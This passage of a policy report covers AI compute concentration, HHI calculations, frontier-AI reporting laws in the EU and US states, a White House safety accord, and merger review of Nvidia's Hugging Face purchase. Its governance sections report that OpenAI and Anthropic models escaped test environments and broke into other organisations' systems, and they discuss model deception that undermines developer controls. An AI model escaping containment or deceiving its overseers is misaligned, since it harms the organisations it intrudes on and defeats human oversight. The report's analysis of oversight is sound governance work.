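OpenAI's figure is firmer, because a separate calculation from its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The evidence for Anthropic conflicts. Its reported cloud bill was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, but the memo put its power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. The memo also came from a competitor writing to its own investors. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. A regulator with the right to see the invoices could resolve this quickly.

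Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, but only 16 million would have been running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The developers' combined share is therefore about 38 per cent with a three-month delay and 51 per cent with a six-month delay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that they probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media, or served smaller developers and users of open-weight models.

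The company that uses a data centre may not be the one that owns it, and the user can change quickly. SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, but in 2026 it agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A regulator who added a list of chip owners to a list of chip users would count those chips twice, once under SpaceX and once under Anthropic.

### One set of chips, two verdicts

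Competition authorities usually summarize market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all holders' percentage shares. A market with a single owner scores 100², or 10,000, and one with many tiny owners scores close to zero. Squaring gives large holders extra weight, which is appropriate if they can do the most harm. American authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. These thresholds come from 2023 guidelines that were still in use in 2026, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) confirms.

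The calculation below uses the holdings that Network World took from Epoch AI's data, with the corrected world total of 20 million.

| Owner | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of world (%) | Squared | Share of the five (%) | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 5.00 | 25.0 | 625 | 35.0 | 1,223 |
| Microsoft | 3.50 | 17.5 | 306 | 24.5 | 599 |
| Amazon | 2.50 | 12.5 | 156 | 17.5 | 306 |
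| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3 | 127 | 15.7 | 248 |
| Oracle | 1.05 | 5.3 | 28 | 7.3 | 54 |
| Total | 14.30 | 71.5 | 1,242 | 100 | 2,430 |

The worldwide figure leaves out the owners of the remaining 28.5 per cent. If none of them is larger than Oracle, they can add at most about 143 points, which would happen if five were exactly Oracle's size and a sixth held the rest. The worldwide HHI therefore lies between 1,242 and 1,385. It is probably near the bottom of that range, because CoreWeave adds only 18 points, xAI adds 8, and the other owners are smaller.

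The world market for AI chips is moderately concentrated, while a market of only the five hyperscalers is highly concentrated. If Amazon bought Oracle, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) would rise by twice the product of their market shares, which is 131 points worldwide and 257 among the five. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it adds more than 100 points to a market's HHI and leaves it above 1,800. The merger would trigger this presumption in the five-company market but not in the world market, where the HHI would reach 1,516 at most.

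Amazon's lawyers would argue for the wide market. They would be right for a customer who wants a few hundred chips, since dozens of neoclouds can supply them, but a developer who needs 200,000 chips in one place has far fewer suppliers. The five hyperscalers are not quite the right market for that developer either, because Meta had no cloud business in early 2026 and the others keep some of their chips for themselves. Google has said roughly how it divides its compute, but Epoch AI finds it unclear how the hyperscalers in general split theirs between customers, their own laboratories and their other products. The HHI for chips that a rival developer could actually rent, the market that matters most to it, therefore cannot be calculated from public figures.

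Errors in the estimates matter much less than the choice of market. If Google's holdings were at either end of their 90 per cent range, 4.25 or 5.85 million, the five companies would contribute about 1,150 or 1,350 points to the worldwide HHI, still in the moderate band. Counting use instead of ownership has a larger effect. With 16 million H100-equivalents running, the five developers contribute only about 325 points, though Google's and Meta's other uses would add to that. The bands are also a policy choice. The previous American guidelines, from 2010, set the threshold for high concentration at 2,500, and even a market made up of only the five hyperscalers would have fallen just short of it.

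### From the world to one country

None of these figures describes a single country. American hyperscalers own data centres on several continents, and Epoch AI does not break down its ownership figures by chip location. A small country might have two AI data centres, one owned by Google with 60,000 H100-equivalents and one owned by a local company with 40,000. The HHI for chips on its soil would be 60² + 40², or 5,200, although the two sites would hold only half a per cent of the world's compute. A regulator there who relied on the worldwide figure would see a moderately concentrated market. The local figure could also mislead, because a developer in that country may be able to rent chips abroad.

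The best count depends on what the institution can do with it. Inspectors can enter only buildings in their own country, so they need to know where the chips are. A legislature can most easily bind companies headquartered in its jurisdiction, wherever they keep their chips, so it needs to know how many chips those companies own. For the United States, the worldwide ownership figures come fairly close to that count. A health ministry that wants to know what would happen if a supplier withdrew needs to know who uses which services, including those that run abroad.

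Data on where compute is located are improving. By September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute across 86 sites. Large sites are easier to find than small ones, so a country with many modest data centres may appear to have less compute than it does. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* compares countries by the megawatts of their data centres. This measure covers more of the total but includes the electricity for cooling and other supporting equipment.

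### Checking a chip count against the electricity meter

A government can check a company's statements about data centres in the country against the electricity they use. CoreWeave's accounts indicate how much power to expect per chip. During 2024 the company added about 197,000 chips, nearly all H100s or the similar H200s, and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip. Each chip draws at most 700 watts, and the other parts of the servers and the network between them use the rest. Epoch AI calculated almost the same figure, 1,454 watts, from the specifications of Nvidia's servers. Cooling and electrical losses raise the building's total demand to between 1.1 and 1.7 times that of the computing equipment.

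Suppose a company reports 100,000 H100s at one site. At full load, the equipment should draw about 147 megawatts and the whole building between 162 and 250. If the meter never passes 90 megawatts, some of the chips are idle or missing. If it reaches 400, the site almost certainly contains equipment the company has not reported. High readings are stronger evidence than low ones because running chips must draw power, while installed chips may be switched off.

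The inspector also needs to know the type of chip. A hundred megawatts of computing equipment can run about 68,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, but about 121,000 if they are Nvidia's later GB200s, which do more computation per watt. It can also be unclear what a power figure covers. OpenAI did not specify whether its 1.9 gigawatts covered only the computing equipment or the whole buildings. Epoch AI thinks equipment only is far more likely, which gives an estimate of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's compute. If the figure covered whole buildings, the estimate would fall to just over 1 million.

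The method's estimates have been close to the figures available for comparison. Epoch AI estimated from CoreWeave's 850 megawatts and the mix of chips on sale that the company was running about 781,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Using the ratio at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, about 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, gives 734,000. Both calculations start from the same 850 megawatts, so their agreement supports only the conversion from megawatts to chips. Revenue provides a more independent check. At market rents, the estimated chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

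Regulators cannot tell from a monthly electricity bill whether a cluster is training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the two uses may draw about the same amount of power.

### Models

It is unclear which measure a regulator should use for models. Revenue, the number of users and the amount of text each model processes would each produce a different ranking. Even revenue, which looks the most solid, is hard to compare because developers record it differently. When a cloud company sold access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic booked the whole sale as revenue and recorded the cloud company's cut as an expense. Epoch AI points out that when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI before 2026 booked only its 20 per cent share. A customer who spent $100 on each would have added $100 to Anthropic's revenue and $20 to OpenAI's. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI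 has received no share of Microsoft's sales, so its revenue would not include those customers' spending.

The OECD also finds market shares hard to obtain, so it instead measures how quickly models replace one another on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the line formed by the cheapest model at each level of quality. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight, and a model typically stayed there for a few months. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer et al., 2025), which the OECD cites, finds that established technology companies and specialised AI developers both often lose their places on the frontier.

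This is good evidence that developers compete hard on quality and price. It is weaker evidence that customers can switch freely, because a model that offers the best value may still win few customers from a rival if those customers have built the rival's product into their software. Falling prices do not always lower bills either, since AI agents process far more text per task than chatbots do. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, and developers in the United States and China make the overwhelming majority of leading models, so a regulator in any other country may find that none of the eight competitors at the frontier is within its jurisdiction.

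Another useful measure is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because it shows how much customers would lose if every closed developer refused to serve them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the lag at four months in June, slightly more than in October 2025. A hospital could probably manage with a model four months behind the best, but a company defending a bank against hackers who have the newest model might need a more recent one.

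Public information rarely shows which chips developers used for their models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40 per cent of the top models on Hugging Face. A regulator who wanted to know whether a leading model depended on one cloud company would usually have to ask the developer.

### Data

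Data are the hardest to measure, because the HHI assumes that no two companies hold the same thing. That is true of chips, but any number of developers can train on the same copy of Wikipedia. If five companies each hold nearly all the useful public text, each has a share close to 100 per cent, and the sum of the squared shares is meaningless. Counting words or gigabytes does not help much, since a small collection of expert-checked medical records may be worth more than a huge number of web pages.

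A regulator can count how many datasets are subject to exclusive rights. The OECD lists exclusive data partnerships among the main risks in the data layer, because they can keep good material from rivals. For models that read chest scans, for example, the regulator would list the collections of scans large and good enough for training, and record who may lawfully use each one and until when. If there are six such collections and one developer has exclusive rights to two, newcomers can still choose from the other four. If it has exclusive rights to five, the owner of the sixth can charge a high price because newcomers have no alternative. The contracts are confidential, so a regulator would need legal power to see them.

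A company that runs a chatbot has exclusive records of how people use it, even without a contract granting exclusivity. It can see what users ask, which answers they reject and how they correct mistakes, and it can use these records to improve the model. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and no newcomer can buy equivalent records on the open market.

The number of users is only a rough measure of this advantage. Some business customers forbid the developer to train on their data, and when a cloud company hosts the model, its contract with the developer determines who may keep users' conversations. A regulator would learn more by asking how many conversations each company may lawfully train on, how long it keeps them, and how much worse its model performs without them. Only the company can measure that difference in performance, by training one version of the model with the conversations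 and another without.

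## Making frontier developers report, undergo audits and admit inspectors

Outsiders can estimate how many chips a developer uses, but only the developer knows what it trained on them and how the model behaved in tests. A legislature can order developers to hand over some of this information. It first has to decide which developers to cover, what they must report, who checks the reports and what happens if a company refuses. The EU and California have binding rules in force, and New York and Illinois have rules that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

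Two hypothetical developers show how much these choices matter. Developer A trained its best model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earns $400 million a year and sells in the EU. Developer B trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $2 billion from older products and keeps its new model for internal use. Both are American and do business in all three states.

### Whom to cover

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues for using training compute, rather than capabilities, to decide which models these laws cover. The laws are meant to catch models that can do serious harm, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training, or even after release. They plan large training runs months ahead, however, and know roughly how many FLOP each will take, so they can tell a regulator before a run starts. Few companies can afford such runs, and they do only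 one or two a year, so a high threshold exempts everyone else. For the companies it covers, the cost of complying is small compared with the cost of training.

The United States tried this first, in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. It also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Later laws left out the cluster requirement and cover only models, so regulators learn very little from them about who owns the chips.

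Compute thresholds go out of date quickly because more companies cross them as chips become cheaper and more plentiful. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, 10^26 FLOP was more than any known training run had used, and GPT-4 had needed about a fifth of that. By the end of 2025, the chips that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using could have performed 10^26 operations in about two and a half days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

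Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP this year would take 3.3 × 10^25 next year, which is about what developer A used. A could then sell the equivalent of last year's best model while staying well below the American threshold. It could also train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let its model compute for longer before answering, and neither adds much to the training total. Belfield concedes that the argument for compute thresholds would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

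The EU's AI Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, and it can change the threshold without a new law. In California, a state department has to review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The European design seems better because training compute is a good basis for requiring a company's first report but not for ending its reporting.

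The American states add a second threshold, revenue, which protects start-ups and is easy to check from a company's accounts. However, developers usually earn revenue only after they have built a model, so a laboratory funded by investors can train one of the world's most capable models before it has sold anything.

### What the EU requires

Under the AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, including the compute used in training, and publish a summary of its training data. If training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice sets deadlines for these reports of between two and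 fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those don't settle the matter, test the model itself, ask for the source code and appoint independent experts to help. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules, refusing access or giving false answers.

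The extent of the Commission's powers beyond fines is disputed. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, cannot keep a model off the European market. Article 93 of the Act does allow the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the penalty for ignoring the request is another fine, so Scannell is close to right about companies that can afford to pay. He also points out that a restriction might achieve little if people could still get the model online.

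The Commission has started with information requests, which it had sent to more than 30 AI companies by early September, according to MLex. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from test environments during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. It was still assessing their replies in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

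### What the three states require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning. The full duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report on the model and its risks.

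California's rules also cover models that a company has not released. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public does not see them.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model's deception counts if it undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might meet none of these conditions.

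New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds and gives companies only 72 hours to report. Companies can already register with the state, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 resembles both laws but also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

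The state fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developer B earns $1 million in less than five hours. The EU could fine it up to $60 million if the AI Act applied to its model. When a state penalizes a developer, the lawsuit and the publicity probably matter more than the money. The state laws may not last, because the federal government has tried to override them.

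### Two developers under each regime

| Regime | Developer A: 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $400 million, sells in the EU | Developer B: 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $2 billion, internal use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Notifies the Commission within two weeks, documents and tests the model, reports serious incidents | Disputed; possibly nothing while the model stays internal |
| California | Nothing | Publishes a framework, sends the state summaries of internal risks, reports critical incidents within 15 days |
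| New York, from 2027 | Nothing | Registers, publishes a framework, reports critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Nothing | Has similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Nothing, unless it signs | Nothing, unless it signs |

Only the EU's rules apply to Developer A. Three per cent of its revenue is $12 million, so its maximum fine is €15 million, a larger share of its revenue than a large company would risk. The US rules do not apply because it is below both the compute and the revenue thresholds. If it had used slightly more than 10^26 FLOP, California would have required it to publish a basic report on release and to disclose incidents. But the state can fine only developers above the revenue threshold, so Developer A could have ignored both duties without risking a penalty.

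Developer B has the more powerful model, yet it may have no obligations to the Commission. The three states will know that B exists and how it says it manages risk, but none of them can test the model. The first Illinois audit will come more than a year after B trained it. The public will see B's general framework but no report on this model until B releases it. By then B's staff may have used the model for months to write code and run experiments, and people who study AI-enabled coups worry about this period of internal use.

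Kwon and Casper (2026) compare European and American rules and count incomplete coverage of companies' internal AI systems among the main gaps in these rules. Some laws cover only models that a company offers externally, while others extend to research and development, and ambiguous wording creates loopholes for internal systems.

### Whether Europe's research exemption covers internal testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts the research, testing and development a company does on a model before placing it on the market or putting it into service. The incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests, so OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious defence. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the inquiry as the first test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

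The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned, temporary trials outside the laboratory. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes these as trials with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. A company whose model escaped can argue that this limit does not apply because it never planned such a trial.

The Commission has two better arguments. It told MLex that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might amount to placing the model on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* supports part of this, arguing that the Act can apply once a company releases a system internally or people in the EU use its output, and that Article 2(8) covers only the time before either kind of release. On that reading, the exemption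 covers an experiment on an unfinished model but not a model that staff use every day.

The other argument is that a company already selling powerful models in the EU must assess risks from their development as well as their use. Article 55 explicitly mentions development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the obligation extends this far.

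Both sides can cite the Act's preamble. It excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But in the next sentence, lawmakers added that models with systemic risk, the category above 10^25 FLOP, should always have to meet the relevant obligations.

Developer B probably has a strong case for the exemption if its staff are still testing the model, but a much weaker one if engineers in Dublin use it to build products for European customers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, finds the Commission's case-by-case approach too uncertain. He wants the Commission to say how it interprets the exemption, and he thinks the Act would need updating if the broad reading turned out to be right. Until a court decides, a company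 can keep its most powerful model internal and argue that the exemption covers it.

### The White House accord

In the United States, the same incidents led to calls for a federal regulator. The chief executive of Google DeepMind asked for a dedicated oversight body, and the White House was reportedly considering an independent regulator, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). The government eventually chose a pledge instead, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.

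Mascellino (2026) describes the accord's four parts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

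On paper, the accord goes further than state law in some respects. Neither California nor New York requires an outside auditor, and the accord covers training as well as release. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). At the end of 2025, the two companies owned about 30 per cent of the world's AI compute.

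Opinions on the accord differ, even among the signatories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, but Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center said, in effect, that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) also notes that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

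Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the industry. A few days later he named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the other three are senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. In early October the Force had no budget or statutory authority. The FTC official, its chairman Andrew Ferguson, was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research non-profit METR over the escaped models. He has legal powers at the FTC that the Force lacks, because the FTC can compel companies to answer.

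At a meeting on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the Force commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. It also planned a system for companies to warn the government about security breaches and similar problems, and its leaders said they would not tolerate late notification. They discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety standards, an option described in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Antitrust law would limit what competitors could agree to through such a body.

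On 3 December the Force and the six companies set the accord's first deadlines.

| What each company promised | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
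| Try to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires any. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The company also chooses the auditor, who reports to the company's own board, so in Bovens's terms the forum is part of the actor. An auditor who finds something alarming can tell the board committee, but the accord provides no next step if the committee does nothing.

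### What an evaluator learns by consent

When a developer cooperates, outsiders can learn things they couldn't work out from chip sales or electricity bills. Anthropic gave access to internal data to METR, which measures how well AI models perform long tasks, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

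METR was also free to criticise Anthropic, and in a separate review it found that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A few days after the assessment, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to its observations of current models.

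However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry about competitors, but a weak reason to withhold the evidence from a public authority with a duty of confidentiality. No such authority took part, so legislators and other readers have to trust METR's judgement and cannot check the estimate themselves.

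California's law handles secrets somewhat better. A company may redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing them, and keep the full version for five years. The state's attorney general could then seek the full version in a lawsuit.

Voluntary access also covers only the developers that agree to it. METR cannot tell whether Anthropic is unusual unless OpenAI and Google open their records in the same way, and a developer with worse findings to reveal has more reason to refuse. Any developer can also offer less access next time. An evaluator that depends on future invitations may be tempted to soften its findings, though METR's criticism of the August report suggests that it did not do so here.

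Most public testing institutes also rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Britain set up the first, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States, Japan, Singapore and others followed. The British institute employs specialists who test models before and after release, and it can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hacking that a private auditor would lack. But it has no legal power to require developers to hand over a model. In June 2026 a US order similarly invited developers to give security agencies early access to their models, without giving the government power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The EU's AI Office is the main exception, because a company that refuses to let it evaluate a model risks a fine.

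### Inspecting the data centre

None of these laws provides for inspections of data centres. The Commission's powers under the AI Act cover documents, models and source code, whereas its competition officials can search a company's offices without warning. A developer that hid a training run from every regulator would be breaking the law in several places, but the regulators might never find out.

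Belfield proposes closing this gap in stages. Auditors of the largest data centres would first receive anonymised reports on how customers use the chips. To check the reports, an auditor could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was busy, not what it was computing, which protects the customer's secrets. But a chip serving customers could look the same as one training a secret model, so the auditor would need a declared schedule to compare the answers with. Inspectors could later visit the site, look for tampering and check the usage reports against what they found and against electricity readings, which are hard to fake.

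Belfield also suggests a stronger penalty than a fine for companies that refuse oversight. Governments could allow a company to assemble a very large number of advanced chips only if it submitted to oversight. Losing access to those chips would hurt a rich developer far more than losing $1 million, because it can't train its next model without them. This rule would also let officials decide who may build frontier models, and a government could use that power against a company it disliked for other reasons.

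## Reviewing mergers, licences and partnerships

A company often needs a competition authority's approval before it can buy another company, whereas a developer can usually train a new model without anyone's permission. The buyer wants a quick decision, which gives it a reason to hand over its records, and an authority that objects does not have to break up a merged company. But the approval requirement applies only to deals that the law treats as mergers, and companies have structured several of the largest AI deals in other ways.

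### The steps of a review

The authority first checks whether it has jurisdiction, which usually depends on the size of the companies or the price of the deal. It then needs a theory of harm, a specific account of how the deal would damage competition. If the two companies sell the same thing, the merged company might raise prices, and the HHI gives a first indication of that risk. If they sell different things, the HHI stays the same, and the usual worry is foreclosure.

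To test a theory of foreclosure, the authority asks whether the merged company could shut rivals out, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether competition would suffer. It uses evidence from the companies' internal documents and sales data, and from the answers of customers and competitors. The authority can then clear the deal, clear it with conditions, or try to stop it.

In the United States, merging companies notify both the FTC and the Justice Department and wait 30 days. The agencies then let the deal close or ask for more information, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains. This "second request" can add months. To block a deal, the agencies have to persuade a court. The European Commission generally has 25 working days to clear a deal or open an in-depth investigation. It can prohibit a deal itself, and the companies would then have to challenge the decision in court. A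 buyer with a deadline therefore has more reason to offer concessions to the Commission than to the US agencies.

### Which authorities can review the Hugging Face deal

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Shareholders will receive about $11.9 billion and employees who stay will receive up to about $1 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's revenue is only about $150 million a year, or about €130 million at $1.15 to the euro.

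| Test | Main requirement | The Hugging Face deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A price above $535.5 million, whatever the size of the companies | Meets it about 22 times over |
| EU, main test | EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two companies | Fails, because Hugging Face earns less than that worldwide |
| EU, alternative test | EU turnover above €100 million for each of at least two companies, spread over several countries | Almost certainly fails, because Hugging Face would have to earn about 77 per cent of its revenue in the EU |

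The American figure comes from the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), which also sets a lower threshold of $133.9 million. For deals valued between the two thresholds, whether the companies must notify also depends on their size. Both EU tests have further conditions (Chambers lists those of the alternative test), but Hugging Face's turnover is too low to meet either test.

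Turnover is a sensible test in industries where a company's sales reflect its importance. Nvidia is paying about 80 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, presumably for its position among developers, which turnover does not measure. Some countries also consider the purchase price. Germany can review a purchase above €400 million if the target has substantial operations there, even if it earns little, and Hugging Face's German users might be enough to meet that condition.

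### How Run:ai reached Brussels

The Commission has already reviewed one Nvidia purchase that was far below its thresholds. Run:ai, an Israeli start-up that makes software for dividing work among a company's AI chips, had negligible revenue when Nvidia agreed to buy it. The deal did not meet Italy's thresholds either, but the Italian competition authority has a "call-in" power to examine smaller deals that could harm competition. On 30 September 2024, it asked the Commission to take over the case.

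Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation allows such a referral if a deal affects trade within the EU and threatens competition in the country requesting the referral. The Commission accepted the case, and Nvidia notified the deal on 15 November. The Commission cleared it without conditions on 20 December (Commission announcement, republished by IEU Monitoring, 2024).

Nvidia sued anyway, probably because the same route could bring its later purchases to Brussels. A few months earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries with no power to review the deal themselves. According to the law firm Weil, that ruling left open whether a call-in power is enough for a country to make a referral. Nvidia argues that Italy's power is too vague and discretionary, because companies should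 be able to tell in advance which authority they must notify. The Commission sees call-ins as a way to catch important purchases of companies with low revenue.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, held a two-day hearing in March 2026, according to MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026). It had not ruled by 5 December. If Nvidia wins, Italy and the seven other countries that had call-in powers in early 2025 could still examine small deals themselves, but probably could not refer them to the European Commission. Germany could still refer the Hugging Face deal if the deal met Germany's own price test.

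Nvidia's complaint about unpredictability has some merit. A commentary from legal publisher Wolters Kluwer warns that, if each country has different call-in powers, companies may notify several authorities as a precaution, at considerable cost to everyone. A single EU threshold based on price would solve this better than eight national powers, but would need new legislation. Meanwhile, national authorities can still challenge a purchase after it closes if a dominant company abused its position by making it.

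Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face purchase. The groups fear that Europe could end its dependence on closed models but become dependent on one company's chips.

### How Nvidia could favour its own chips

Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, according to NVIDIA's announcement. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use it. It also maintains Transformers, a free software library that helps developers run models on chips from different manufacturers.

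An owner that sells chips could favour its own without banning competing chips. If a hospital searched the site for a model that reads chest scans, the site could list models tuned for Nvidia's chips first and offer Nvidia hardware by default for running them. Its engineers could adapt the library to Nvidia's next chip before launch, but adapt it to a chip from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, six months later. By then many buyers would have tested AMD's chip and found it slow or unreliable. Nvidia might also see from the site's records which customers were trying competing chips.

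The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give it control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI", and whether it could use that control against rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Officials have also asked how the deal would affect websites that compete with Hugging Face. By 29 October the department had not publicly announced a second request or a challenge, 方 (2026) noted in the Taiwanese report *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*.

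These questions are part of a wider investigation that began under President Biden and covers Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices. According to *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, 鲍's Chinese account of the Reuters report, investigators are asking, among other things, whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, that would be evidence that Nvidia already uses scarce chips to win sales in other markets. An investigation is not proof of wrongdoing, and this one may never lead to a lawsuit.

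### What the evidence would have to show

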